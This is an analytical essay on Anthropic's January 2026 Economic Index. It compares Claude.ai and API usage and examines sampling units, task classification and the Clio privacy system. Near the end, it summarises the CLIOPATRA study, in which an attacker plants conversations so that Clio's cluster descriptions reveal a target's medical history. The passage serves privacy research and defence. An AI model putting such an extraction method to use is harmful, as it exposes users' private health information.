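# Consumer and API use of Claude compared: Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index

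## The Economic Index and the two ways of reaching Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people and businesses do with Claude, the family of AI models that the company Anthropic develops and sells. The fourth report, dated 15 January 2026, compares two ways of reaching the same models (Anthropic, 2026). One is Claude.ai, the website where people type to Claude in a chat window. The other is the application programming interface, or API, through which software sends requests to Claude, often without anyone typing. Anthropic drew about one million conversations from Claude.ai and about one million records from its API, from the same week in November 2025, and used Claude to label them.

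Of the API records, 74% were labeled as work, compared with 46% of the Claude.ai conversations. "Directive" use, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, made up 64% of use on the API and 32% on Claude.ai.

The difference between the channels is probably partly that businesses hand work over to Claude while consumers talk things through with it. Anthropic also attributes part of the difference to the format of the records. A Claude.ai conversation can run to many turns, but an API record is one prompt and one response, which leaves little room for back-and-forth, whoever sent it. Every contrast between the channels may therefore reflect both who is using Claude and what for, and how Anthropic divided the records.

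In a shorter summary of the findings, Anthropic says it expects tasks to move from Claude.ai to the API as Claude becomes more reliable at them. It would treat such a move as an early sign of economic effects, because AI's effect on productivity depends on businesses adopting it. To interpret the two channels this way, readers need to know which differences between them are economic and which result only from how usage is recorded.

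### Why a company studies its own logs

Before the Index, economists mostly studied AI at work by forecasting which jobs it could affect, running experiments on particular kinds of work, or surveying people. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the paper behind the first edition, argued that none of these methods could follow real use as the models changed. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 39% of working-age US adults said they had used generative AI. That figure shows how many people have tried it, but not much about whether they use it to fix code or plan a holiday. Anthropic has millions of logs containing the requests themselves, so it can repeat its count of uses every few months without relying on people's memory of what they typed.

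The log ends with Claude's answer, so it doesn't show what the user does with it afterward. In its launch post for the Index, Anthropic (2025) gave the example of a user who asks for a complete memo and then rewrites it. The log would show Claude doing the whole job, even though the user did part of it. Logs from one company also leave out everything people do with rival models. Because Anthropic markets Claude as a coding model, one would expect a lot of programming in the data. Anthropic said at the outset that it did not regard its sample as representative of AI use in general.

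The company has since partly returned to surveys. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions, explaining that "usage data only carries so much information".

The January report's lead authors, Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, were measuring their own company's product. McCrory is Anthropic's chief economist. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), he told a forum at Harvard that his team tries to weigh the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests. Anthropic publishes the aggregated data with each report, and outside economists have used it. Anthropic cites work by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen on the labour market as an example. Publishing the data provides a real but partial check, because outsiders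 can rework the totals but cannot read the transcripts to check whether Claude labelled them correctly.

### A chat window and a program

A student who wants help with an essay might open Claude.ai, paste in her draft and ask whether the argument holds together. Claude says the second paragraph is weak. She disagrees, explains what she meant, asks for two other ways to say it, picks one and then asks about the conclusion. At each step she reads the answer and decides what to ask next.

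A firm that receives a few thousand emails a day might have a developer write a program to sort them. For each email, the program sends Claude the text and a fixed set of instructions to label it as billing, complaint or sales. Claude returns a label, and the program files the email under it. Each request includes nothing from earlier ones, and no employee needs to see the exchanges.

The details of the second case are hypothetical, but the task is an ordinary one. When Anthropic grouped the API requests by similarity, one group was "Classify and categorize emails into predefined labels", which accounted for 0.23% of the traffic, or around 2,300 records in a sample of a million. Writing personalised sales emails to other businesses accounted for about twice as much, 0.47%. API traffic contains a great many small uses like these.

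An API is a fixed set of rules by which one program can ask another for something. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which first brought API data into the Index, described API users as reaching Claude "programmatically" rather than through a web page. The January data cover only the "first-party" API, meaning requests that go straight to Anthropic. They exclude requests that firms send to Claude through another company's cloud service.

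Anthropic often calls the Claude.ai sample "consumer data" and the API sample "enterprise data", noting each time that these labels are only mostly accurate. For example, an accountant who drafts a client letter on her personal Claude.ai subscription is in the consumer data. Developers also use the API to build Claude into their own products, so an "enterprise" record may come from a member of the public using another company's chatbot.

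Programmers make the distinction even less clear. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, sends its requests through the API, and by February 2026 it accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic, as Anthropic (2026) noted in the March edition. For many of those requests, a person started the job and is waiting for the result. The API is best thought of as a technical route that businesses use heavily, and a request sent through it does not necessarily come from a business.

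### From a request to an occupation

To compare millions of requests, Anthropic uses a common list of tasks from the US Department of Labor's O*NET (Occupational Information Network) database, which describes occupations by the tasks their workers perform. The database contains nearly 20,000 task statements. A second official scheme, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), sorts occupations into 22 major groups, such as Management or Computer and Mathematical.

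Suppose someone pastes in a script that keeps crashing and asks Claude to fix it. The matching then goes in steps:

1. Claude, working as a classifier, picks the O*NET task that fits the exchange best, here modifying software to correct errors.
2. O*NET ties that task to an occupation, in this case software developer.
3. The SOC places software developers in the Computer and Mathematical group, and the request adds one to that group's count.

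This task was the most common in both channels in November 2025. Anthropic found it in 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% of API records.

An official list is useful because many other statistics are linked to it. Once a request is matched to an occupation, one can look up what people in that occupation earn, how much schooling they have and how many of them there are. In the first edition, for instance, Anthropic could compare the 37.2% of Claude conversations in the Computer and Mathematical group with the 3.4% of US workers who hold such jobs.

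The matched occupation describes the request, not the person who made it. Handa and colleagues give the example of questions about nutrition, some of which come from dietitians and many, presumably, from people planning their own meals. Coursework help, such as the student's request about her essay, goes mostly into the group called Educational Instruction and Library, which is named after the jobs of teachers and librarians. A large figure for that group on Claude.ai therefore mostly reflects use by students.

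Managers were 23% of respondents to the June 2026 survey, yet management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. This seems plausible, although the respondents were not a representative group.

The list itself has two further weaknesses. First, O*NET describes existing jobs, so a task newly created by AI has no entry and is counted under the nearest one. For this reason, Anthropic also groups similar requests directly from the data, without a preset list. The email-sorting group is one of these "request clusters". Second, task statements don't indicate how large a task is. Correcting errors in software might mean changing one line or reworking an entire codebase, and those have very different consequences for the people who do such work. The January report added several new measures, which Anthropic calls "primitives",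 partly to capture such differences. They include how long a task would take a person and whether Claude completed it.

### Six reports, and one week in November

Anthropic launched the Index on 10 February 2025 with data from Claude.ai alone. The second report (Anthropic, 2025) came out on 27 March and covered use after the release of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Appel and colleagues added data from API customers in the third, on 15 September 2025. The January 2026 report was the fourth. A fifth followed on 24 March 2026, with data from February, and a sixth in June. The sixth appears to be the latest, because in mid-November 2026 the Index's home page still listed 26 June as the date of the last update.

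All the November data come from the 13th to the 20th of the month. The June edition, for which Anthropic had switched to sampling every day, shows variation that a single week can miss. Personal use of Claude's chat products rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The November week included a weekend, so the weekend effect should roughly average out, but seasonal effects cannot average out within a week. Mid-November is term time in much of the world, and by the February sample coursework had dropped from 19% of Claude.ai conversations to 12%, which Anthropic attributes partly to students' winter break.

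The model also dates the figures. Most of the sampled use ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the sample week fell just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. When the report came out in January, Anthropic was already describing Claude as "substantially more powerful" than it had been when the sample was taken. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and by June it was describing Claude models that worked on their own for hours at a time. It has since released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote over 11 days, largely without human help.

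Some of the November figures will have aged faster than others. How often Claude succeeded, and on how long a task, depends directly on how good the model was, and that model was well behind the current ones. The difference in behavior between a program sorting email and a student revising an essay depends less on the model, so it will probably last longer.

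## What one record is in each sample

A student who spends an hour revising an essay on Claude.ai produces one record that Anthropic might sample, however many messages she sends. A firm that sorts a thousand emails through the API produces a thousand records, which seems fair because each email is a separate small job. The counts are harder to compare when one piece of work goes through the API in many steps, because Anthropic counts each step.

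An API record is a single request and its answer, though Anthropic notes in the January report that some records come from the middle of a longer session. Anthropic had little choice but to count these requests separately, because API requests "arrive independently, with no metadata linking them to prior exchanges". A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, which the classifier can read from beginning to end, because Anthropic runs the chat window and keeps the exchanges together.

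### What the classifier sees of a longer session

A program that holds a conversation through the API normally has to resend the earlier messages with every new one. When a user of a language-learning app asks her fifth question, for example, the request contains her first four questions, Claude's four answers and the new question. A record from the middle of a session can therefore hold much of that session in its prompt.

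Anthropic does not say in the January report whether the classifier's input includes these resent messages, which affects the labels. If the newest message is "make it shorter", for example, the history would show that the user is cutting down a press release, but without it the classifier would have to infer the task from Claude's answer alone.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic calls the records "isolated user-assistant pairs" and elsewhere "single-turn interactions", which suggests one message and one answer with nothing before them. But its results are hard to reconcile with that reading. Automation made up about three-quarters of API use and directive use 64%, so roughly one record in ten must have fallen under the other automation pattern, the feedback loop, in which the user hands over a task and then corrects Claude as it goes. That pattern would be hard to recognize without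 the earlier messages, although a message like "still getting the same error" would reveal it. It seems more likely than not that the classifier receives at least some of the earlier messages, but only Anthropic can confirm this.

Either way, the text the classifier receives ends with Claude's answer. If the user then replies that the code still crashes, that reply is part of a different record.

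### Long sessions count many times over

To see how this affects the totals, suppose customers run 100 sessions through the API. The software makes one call to Claude in 90 of them and 20 calls in each of the other 10.

| Sessions | Number | Calls in each | API records | Share of sessions | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 1 | 90 | 90% | 31% |
| Long | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10% | 69% |

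If the long sessions are all programming and the short ones are all email sorting, then programming is 10% of the sessions but 69% of the records. On Claude.ai, the same 100 sessions would be 100 conversations, and programming would be 10% of them. A larger random sample of API records would only estimate the 69% more precisely.

If a share *p* of sessions make *k* calls each and the rest make one, the long sessions' share of records is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). The same formula can be used to estimate a group's share of sessions from its share of records. In November, Anthropic matched 46% of API records to the Computer and Mathematical group, which is mostly coding. If those sessions averaged ten calls and all others made one, they would account for about 8% of sessions. If they averaged three calls, it would be about 22%. The group's share of records could also understate its share of sessions,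 for instance if customer-service chats tend to take more calls than coding jobs do. Anthropic doesn't publish the averages, and without anything linking the requests it may not know them.

Calls are the better count for finding where Claude's workload comes from, and sessions are better for finding how many jobs people bring to it. API customers pay for the text that Claude reads and writes, so twenty calls usually cost more than one. The Computer and Mathematical group took 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API calls, but these shares are not directly comparable because a conversation counts once whether it has one message or forty, while each call counts separately. With matching units, the 12-percentage-point gap could be wider, or it could disappear.

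Neither sample counts people, so someone who starts fifty conversations in a week has fifty chances of appearing in the Claude.ai data. Anthropic says its earlier work found little difference between sampling conversations at random and sampling evenly across users, so heavy users probably don't distort the Claude.ai results much. It mentions no such check for the API, where heavy users probably matter more because a single company's program can send more requests in an hour than a person types in a year.

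The pool of API customers may also have changed between editions. In a footnote to the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had drawn the API records at random from a pool of customers who made up roughly half of direct API traffic. In January, Anthropic referred only to its first-party API traffic and did not mention a pool. If it had widened the pool, new customers could explain some of the changes between August and November, such as the rise of about 3 percentage points in office and administrative tasks, to 13% of API records. Anthropic interprets that rise as businesses automating more of their back-office work, which may well be right.

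### "Mostly" consumers and "mostly" businesses

Anthropic says only that the two samples "mostly" represent consumers and businesses, and the labels for the purpose of each exchange give a rough idea of how closely the samples match those groups. On Claude.ai, 46% of conversations were labeled as work, so nearly half of the "consumer" sample appears to be people doing their jobs. About a quarter of the "enterprise" records from the API were not labeled as work.

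Anthropic sorted the records by product, so these figures don't mean that it put any in the wrong sample. But a product is a poor guide to who is using it. An accountant might draft client letters on a personal subscription. If a hobbyist buys API access and writes a script to caption his old family photographs, his records can end up in the "enterprise" data.

The unit of counting adds to the confusion about products built on the API, such as the language-learning app. A learner's half-hour chat would count as one conversation on Claude.ai but as a series of separate records through the app, so the same conversation with the same model could look quite different in the data.

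Neither sample includes users on the Team and Enterprise plans, under which an organization buys access to the chat window for its staff. The January report covers only the individual plans, which are Free, Pro and Max. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the release labels the Claude.ai file "Claude AI (Free and Pro)", but the report mentions Max several times, so the label is probably left over from the September edition, whose sample had only Free and Pro accounts.

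The API sample excludes use through outside cloud services, including Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex, which Anthropic names in the March 2026 edition. Large firms that already buy computing from Amazon or Google may find it easier to get Claude there too, so the direct API may lean toward smaller companies and independent developers. The January report gives no figure for how much use either gap leaves out.

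The missing Team and Enterprise accounts are the bigger problem for comparing the channels. The people on those plans are employees typing into a chat window. With their conversations, one could compare businesses with consumers on the same product, and then compare chat with API use among businesses. Without them, the type of customer and the type of product change together. If API use turns out to be more hands-off, the reason might be that businesses prefer to delegate, or that nobody is present to reply when software calls the API, and one cannot separate these explanations using the two samples alone.

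### What Anthropic removed, and what each file contains

After drawing the Claude.ai sample, Anthropic removed conversations that its systems had flagged as possible safety violations. It does not describe a matching step for the API.

The geographic analysis locates conversations by internet address, so Anthropic also excluded traffic whose address was a poor guide to location. This included traffic through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is, through hosting services, and through "anycast" addresses, which servers in several places share. Anthropic left out the Seychelles and Wyoming too, because a large fraction of the use from each during the sample week was abusive. Its charts show only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample and US states with at least 100.

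Anthropic mentions excluding the Seychelles and Wyoming only for the geographic analysis, so some of their traffic may remain in the worldwide figures. This could slightly affect measures of delegation, because abuse can look a lot like automation. In the August data, Anthropic noticed that a good part of Utah's use might be coordinated abuse and that directive use there was far above average. It kept Utah in after checking that this traffic was not driving the results.

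All of the geographic data comes from Claude.ai. Anthropic's documentation gives API figures only at the global level. API requests would also be difficult to locate, since the address behind a request often belongs to a server, and a firm in Lagos may rent its servers in Virginia. Anthropic's finding that richer countries use Claude more collaboratively therefore applies to Claude.ai users and may not hold for businesses using the API in those countries.

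The API file includes information on cost and length, which the Claude.ai file lacks. For each task, it gives the average cost and the average prompt and response lengths in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic publishes these as indexes, with 1.0 as the average. An index of 1.5 for prompt length means that prompts for that task were 50% longer than average. Readers can therefore work out that one task costs twice as much as another, but not what either costs in dollars. In the September edition, Anthropic took the average across tasks without weighting them by use, so a rare task counted as much as the most common one.

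Resent messages also complicate the prompt lengths. For the September edition, Anthropic counted everything in a request as input: the messages, any files and the system prompt, which holds the customer's standing instructions to Claude. Across tasks, prompts that were 1% longer went with responses 0.38% longer. Anthropic took long prompts as a sign that complex work needs a lot of background information, reasoning that customers pay for every token and so have a motive to send only what the task requires.

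That makes sense for a single request. But the twentieth call in a session may include the text of the previous nineteen, which would make its prompt long even if the user only wants to change one word. Some of the variation in prompt length probably reflects how far into a session each record fell. A business using the September result to decide how much information to gather before using Claude should allow for this.

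### Claude Code

The counting problem is probably most serious for Claude Code, because it works in many small steps. If a developer asks it to fix a login page, it might open several files, search for the function that checks passwords, run the tests, change two lines and run the tests again, sending several requests to Claude along the way. Those requests might match different O*NET tasks, such as reviewing code, testing software and correcting errors. This one fix could therefore appear in the API sample as half a dozen records covering several kinds of work.

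In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic used this effect to explain why the growth of coding on the API since November had barely concentrated use in a few tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API records in February, compared with 32% in November, because Claude Code had spread its work over many task labels. The concentration of API use therefore depends partly on how finely software divides its work, which has little to do with how specialized its users are.

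The November sample probably contains some Claude Code traffic, in an unknown quantity. The January report never mentions Claude Code by name, but its definition of the API sample does not exclude it. In a footnote to the March edition, Anthropic confirms that the February data include Claude Code and writes that it "has grown to represent a large share" of sampled traffic, which suggests that it was present before in smaller amounts.

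This uncertainty limits what one can conclude from the API's 46% coding share. If Claude Code accounts for much of it, part of what Anthropic calls enterprise use is individual developers, and each of their requests counts many times. If Claude Code accounts for very little, the share better reflects software that companies have built on Claude. A breakdown of the November records by product would show which is the case, but the published API file labels everything "1P API".

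### How the design changed in June 2026

By the June 2026 edition, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer captured how people were using Claude, and it rebuilt much of its sampling. It now samples every day instead of during single weeks, which allows analysis down to the hour, and publishes the results by month. It groups ordinary chats with those from Cowork, a product for handing Claude longer tasks, under the name "Claude conversations". It reports Claude Code separately from both these conversations and the rest of the API.

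Anthropic also analyzes Claude Code by session. The median session that produced a blog post or an article contained a single prompt from a person, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one. A sample built like November's would have recorded each of Claude Code's calls in that session separately, with no sign that the person had written only one prompt.

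For the survey it linked to usage data, Anthropic sampled by person. It took up to 20 sessions from each respondent, across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, and left out anyone with fewer than five. The cap keeps the heaviest users from dominating the sample, as they can in a random sample of conversations or API records.

The new design makes the later figures easier to interpret but harder to compare with the older ones. The API category probably included Claude Code in November but did not in June. If coding's share of the API category were lower in June, the reason could be that businesses used the API less for coding, or only that Anthropic now counted Claude Code separately.

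## How the transcripts were analysed without researchers reading them

Anthropic's researchers wrote the January report without reading through the two million records it describes. They used a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", in which Claude reads the transcripts and the researchers see only totals and short descriptions of groups of transcripts. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the system was built because people share private and commercial matters with Claude, some of what they write would distress a human reviewer, and they send millions of messages a day, more than any team could read.

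The drawback is that if Claude misreads a transcript, no researcher will notice. How much readers can trust the figures therefore depends on how Clio works and how well Anthropic has tested it. The system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to a note on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

### From raw text to a published row

Suppose Marta, who owns Finch Lane Bakery in Ludlow, pastes in an email from her flour supplier and asks Claude to write a firm reply about a third late delivery. She then asks for a shorter version that mentions the £340 of orders she lost. The example is invented, but the steps below are those Tamkin and colleagues describe.

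Clio first records several attributes of the conversation, called facets. A short program can count the messages. For other facets, Claude answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user's overall request was. The prompt instructs Claude to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all proper nouns. For Marta, Claude might leave out the bakery and the town and write that the user wanted to draft and shorten a complaint to a supplier about repeated late deliveries.

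A smaller model then turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map. Sentences with similar meanings are placed near each other, so Marta's sentence would be close to one about a plumber complaining to a parts wholesaler and far from one about a request to fix a website.

Clio divides the map into clusters with a standard method called k-means. It places *k* center points, assigns every sentence to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its sentences, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. *k* can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the values they use secret, because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

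Next, Claude names and describes each cluster. It gets 50 summaries picked at random from the cluster and the 50 closest ones from outside it. It then writes a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description that fit the first set but not the second. If Marta's cluster holds 1,000 conversations, her summary has a 5% chance of being among the 50 picked from it. Otherwise, her conversation only adds one to the cluster's count.

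Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for about 40 related clusters at a time, merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match the clusters in it. The number of groups shrinks by a constant ratio from level to level. With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one-tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

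Finally, Claude audits each name and description, scoring it from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (no identifying details). Clio drops anything below 3. In one example from the auditing prompt, a request for help with a bubble-tea shop's website gets a 2 because it includes the shop's name. A cluster description that mentioned Finch Lane Bakery should therefore fail.

In the layout that Anthropic documents for the January data, Marta's cluster would produce rows like these, along with columns for the dates, the product and the place:

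| Facet | Level | Variable | Cluster name | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | 0 | request_count | Write complaint emails to business suppliers | 1,000 |
| request | 0 | request_pct | Write complaint emails to business suppliers | 0.1 |

Level 0 is the most detailed of three levels. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the first step, in which Claude reads every conversation.

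### Sorting by a fixed list

The request clusters are built from the bottom up. Claude also assigns Marta's conversation an O*NET task, working from the top down through the official list.

The list of 19,530 task statements is too long for a single prompt, so Handa and colleagues used Clio's hierarchy method to arrange it under 474 middle-level groups and 12 top-level ones. Claude first decides whether a conversation could involve an occupational task. If so, it picks one of the top-level groups, then one of the groups beneath it, then one task. If it picks the wrong top-level group, it can't correct the error in later steps. Each group has about 40 members on average, so Claude compares around 90 options instead of nearly 20,000.

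Marta's request would probably be matched to a task about business correspondence and so count toward Office and Administrative Support. When a task belongs to several occupations, Handa and colleagues split its count equally among them.

Anthropic's researchers checked 150 task assignments by hand. They used conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's policy lets them read those. They found the top-level choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases, the middle level in 91.3% and the final task in 86%. With only 150 examples, the true figure for the final task could be from about 80% to 91%. People who send feedback may also use Claude differently from people who don't.

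Handa and colleagues also assigned each cluster from 2.8 million conversations to an O*NET task and compared the results with those from sorting conversations individually. For broad occupational groups, the two methods' shares of conversations had a correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Much of the disagreement arises because O*NET has many near-duplicate tasks. For instance, it has one task for troubleshooting software problems and another for the first steps of debugging, and a conversation might reasonably fit either.

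Claude could easily assign similar requests to slightly different tasks in the two samples, for example if API prompts tend to use more technical wording. The contrast between the channels in coding or office work as a whole is therefore more reliable than a ranking of individual tasks.

### What is too small to publish

Marta's cluster appears in the data only because it is large enough. In January, Anthropic said that it filters out any cell "with fewer than 15 conversations and 5 unique user accounts". A cell is any group that it counts, such as a country, or one task within a country. Read literally, the rule would keep a cell with 40 conversations from a single account, because only the number of accounts is too low. Handa and colleagues describe the same numbers as a minimum of 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so the actual rule is almost certainly stricter.

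For request clusters, the minimum is 500 conversations and 250 accounts. Anthropic doesn't explain why this differs from the minimum for O*NET tasks. The reason may be that Claude writes the cluster names, which could include private information from the conversations, while O*NET task names come from a government list. In a sample of one million, 500 conversations is 0.05%, so there can be at most 2,000 request clusters at the most detailed level.

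Anthropic gives these thresholds in its chapter on geography, which covers only Claude.ai. Anthropic probably applies them to the API too, but it doesn't say so or explain what counts as one API account. A Claude.ai account usually belongs to one person, while an API account may belong to a company whose app has thousands of users.

If a company counts as one account, the thresholds protect the people using its app rather well, since even five accounts could represent tens of thousands of users. The company itself is less protected, because a task with 3,000 records could clear the five-account minimum even if one firm sent 2,990 of them. A competitor who guessed which firm it was would learn a good deal about its business. Tamkin and colleagues do treat information as private if it could identify a small business.

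The account minimum could also distort the comparison between the channels. Suppose a language-learning app accounts for 2% of API traffic, or 20,000 records in the sample, and 30 other customers have built something similar. Anthropic would not publish this group as a request cluster, because it has only 31 accounts and the minimum is 250. If 20,000 people practiced their Spanish on Claude.ai instead, their cluster would meet the minimum. The API's request clusters may therefore lean toward generic jobs that many customers share, such as sorting email, and miss large uses that only a few companies have built. This matters much less for the O*NET tasks, which need only five accounts.

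Records below a threshold stay in the totals. Anthropic labels them "not_classified", together with records that Claude could not classify, and does not report the two groups separately. A large "not_classified" share might therefore mean that people used Claude in many unusual ways, or that Claude often failed to classify the records. The label "none" instead means that an attribute is absent, as when a conversation fits none of the five patterns of collaboration.

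Leaving unclassified records in or out can change a result noticeably. One chapter of the January report puts Computer and Mathematical tasks at 46% of API records and 34% of Claude.ai conversations, while another puts them at 52% and 36%. Anthropic's documentation defines occupational shares as percentages of classified tasks, which probably explains the higher figures. If so, roughly 12% of API records and 6% of Claude.ai conversations had no published task, and the gap between the channels is then 12 percentage points with unclassified records included and 16 without them.

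Readers can sometimes work out a hidden number by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), written for a later project, gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not consider this a breach of privacy unless it also reveals something about an identifiable person or organization.

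### How accurate Clio is

Tamkin and colleagues did have to read some conversations to test Clio. They reviewed 200 without any account details, half of them random Claude.ai conversations and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. They judged Claude's summaries accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the requests. They also checked 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

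They then tested the whole process on data with known answers. They chose 20 topics and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations into its own small clusters, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set, about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. They suspect this was partly because Claude was reluctant to write convincing examples.

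The 94% figure probably overstates how well Clio sorts real conversations. Claude wrote each of these conversations around a chosen topic and then sorted them, but real users sometimes change topics. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered more than one topic, and Clio assigns each conversation to a single cluster.

All of these tests used chats, which matters more for comparing the two channels. An API prompt might contain a long contract and a page of standing instructions, or a fragment of code with no explanation. Tamkin and colleagues' figures don't show how well Claude summarizes such material. If Claude summarizes it less accurately than chats, some of the apparent difference between consumers and businesses could come from Clio's mistakes. Anthropic checked the new questions in the January report on a mix of internal and synthetic API data,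 but that check did not test the clusters.

The clusters also vary by chance. In the 2026 appendix, Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that one topic may be split across several. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what the categories contain. By that advice, the difference between invoice processing (0.24% of API traffic in November) and email sorting (0.23%) deserves little weight.

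### Anonymized, aggregated and private data

Anthropic describes its transcripts as anonymized, its results as aggregated and its methods as privacy-preserving. These terms mean different things, and none implies differential privacy, which is a much stricter standard.

Data are anonymized if nobody can connect them to a particular person. Deleting names is often not enough, since a summary could mention the only heart surgeon on a small island. For its newer data releases, Anthropic uses three criteria from draft European guidelines: no record should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to match a record to other information about that person, and no record should support a specific conclusion about an individual. In the January report, Anthropic calls the transcripts that Claude read "anonymized" but doesn't say what it removed from them.

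Aggregated data are totals over many records, but a total can still reveal information about particular people. For example, if all five accounts in a cell belong to staff at one clinic, the cell describes what that clinic does.

"Privacy-preserving" has no fixed definition. For Clio, it means four safeguards: an instruction to leave private details out of the summaries, minimum cluster sizes, a similar instruction for the cluster descriptions, and a final audit.

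Differential privacy is a mathematical property that Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. Take a procedure *M* that involves some randomness, and two datasets *D* and *D′* that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The bound holds whichever dataset has the extra record, so adding or removing Marta's conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, and a reader of the results learns very little about whether her conversation was in the data, however much they already know about her. A common looser version adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

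Adding random noise to a count is enough to meet the definition. One conversation changes a count by at most one, and noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε hides a change of that size.

A fixed threshold does not satisfy differential privacy. Suppose a cell has 14 conversations from six accounts, and Marta's would be the fifteenth. Anthropic publishes the cell if her conversation is in the sample and withholds it otherwise, so someone who knew about the other 14 could tell whether hers was there. Including her conversation raises the probability of seeing the cell from 0 to 1, which no value of ε permits. In practice, hardly anyone would know about the other 14, so thresholds still offer decent protection against ordinary curiosity.

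Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, and explain that such guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that produces rich descriptions in words. Instead, they measured how much private information got through. Claude rated text from 5,000 sampled conversations on the five-point privacy scale at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After summarisation, about 1.5% did. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

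The researchers also tested Claude as an auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details. It classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that Clio rarely leaks private details by accident. But the audit that protects the results and the test that measured their privacy both relied on a prompted model, so both could miss the kinds of detail that Claude tends to overlook.

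### Attacks and alternatives

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an attacker could extract private information from Clio. They ran a local copy on public chats and invented medical ones, so no real Claude user was at risk. The attacker could add conversations to the data and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. In the setup most favorable to the attacker, the cluster descriptions revealed the target's medical history in 65% of cases, and the attacker's confident answers were almost always right. With 100,000 chats in the data, fewer targets were vulnerable, but the confident answers were just as reliable. Clio's auditing step failed to detect major leaks.

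When Annamalai and colleagues reported this to Anthropic, the company acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and listed protections it was exploring, including better filtering of personal details and tighter access to Clio. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic argued that planting conversations would be extremely difficult in practice. It announces the sampling dates only after a study. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

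Annamalai and colleagues are unconvinced. They point out that automated accounts already send Claude traffic on a large scale, and that more people will know a study's design in advance as Anthropic gives more outside researchers access. They think only a formal guarantee would be enough.

The risk of private details leaking from the January data seems small. The O*NET tables contain only labels from a fixed list, with no free text where a medical history could appear, and each request cluster had to include at least 250 accounts. But keeping the sampling dates secret now protects the Economic Index less than before, because Anthropic has sampled every day since the June 2026 edition.

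The best-known differentially private alternative to Clio is *Urania* (2025). *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio. In Urania, a model still extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation. But for each cluster, Urania adds noise to the count and to the choice of the most frequent keywords, and it bases the description on those keywords instead of on individual summaries. A detail that only Marta mentioned is therefore very unlikely to appear in the description.

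Google has used Urania to study what people ask of its image generator, Nano Banana. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), Urania leaked little when an attacker tried to tell whether a given conversation was in the data, and evaluators preferred its cluster summaries to those of a non-private method. Google has an interest in this debate, and Kairouz, one of Clio's critics, works there, but the result is evidence against the idea that a formal privacy guarantee must make the descriptions useless.

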